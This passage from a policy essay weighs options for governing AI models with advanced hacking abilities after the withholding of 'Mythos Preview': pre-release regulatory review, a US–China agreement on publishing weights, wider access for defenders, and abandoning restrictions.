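*The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* calls for a regulator that can test a model before broad release and hold it back if it crosses a defined line, but that would not interfere with training. The best argument for this is that only Anthropic's own judgement kept Mythos Preview from the public in April, and the next company may judge differently. A common rule would also keep careful companies from losing customers to less careful rivals in the same country.

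But the rule would not bind a rival abroad. If an equivalent Chinese model appears five months later, the review will have delayed hackers by five months at most, and it may have delayed American defenders by as long. Tech Policy Press argues that risk requirements should also cover open-weight models, without banning them. That may be difficult in the United States. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models. Politicians could also abuse the power to block a release. The Center for American Progress would allow only temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

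#### An agreement with China

Just Security argued in the spring that extending safeguards to Chinese open models would take negotiation as well as regulation. China has its own reasons to want an agreement. Its companies had no early access to Mythos Preview, and criminals can use a published model to attack Chinese banks as easily as American ones. An agreement not to publish the weights of models above a certain level of hacking ability would be easier to monitor than most arms agreements, because anyone can see when weights are published.

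Neither government could undo a violation of the agreement, and developers in other countries might never join it. Both governments would also remain free to use the withheld models themselves. The agreement could therefore keep a new ability from ransomware gangs and smaller states for some time, but it would do almost nothing to constrain Chinese or American intelligence services. The July talks on distillation produced no concrete Chinese commitments, which suggests that even a narrow deal would take a while.

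#### Wider access for defenders and allies

Ferren, a former US defence official, wants to give advanced tools to as many defenders as possible, even if some malicious users also gain access. He expects China to obtain its own equivalent of Mythos whatever the US government does, so he would use the time before then to patch vulnerabilities. He wants the government to pay for access when companies find it unprofitable, and to test open-source projects and industrial control systems that get too little attention.

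Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly told G7 leaders that the June order showed the danger of depending on American models. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guaranteed access and keep open-weight models in reserve. They warn that politics could disrupt this reserve more easily than people assume, for example through a US ban on Chinese models.

Each additional user adds to the risk of a leak, which helps explain why the Trump administration reportedly resisted Anthropic's plan to admit about 70 more organisations to Project Glasswing. Wider access also doesn't ease the shortage of people to make repairs, which Ferren's proposals for funding and testing only partly address.

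#### Giving up on restricting models

Some critics think restriction is the wrong approach altogether. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that governments drop export controls that fail to achieve their aims, and keep a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools spread widely. Another essay in Just Security argues that export controls may buy time but probably cannot succeed when developers worldwide build on open-weight releases. The strongest form of this argument is that a restriction burdens every legitimate user from the first day, while a hacker needs only one unrestricted source to avoid it.

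This view underrates the time that restrictions give defenders. In the first months of Project Glasswing, Mozilla could repair Firefox while most attackers had no model as good as Mythos Preview to search it for flaws. The critics are right that once open-weight developers reach an ability, nobody can keep it from hackers permanently. But if Moonshot's forecast is even roughly correct, chip controls could postpone that date for the next generation of models. Governments can also arrest hackers whether or not models are restricted.
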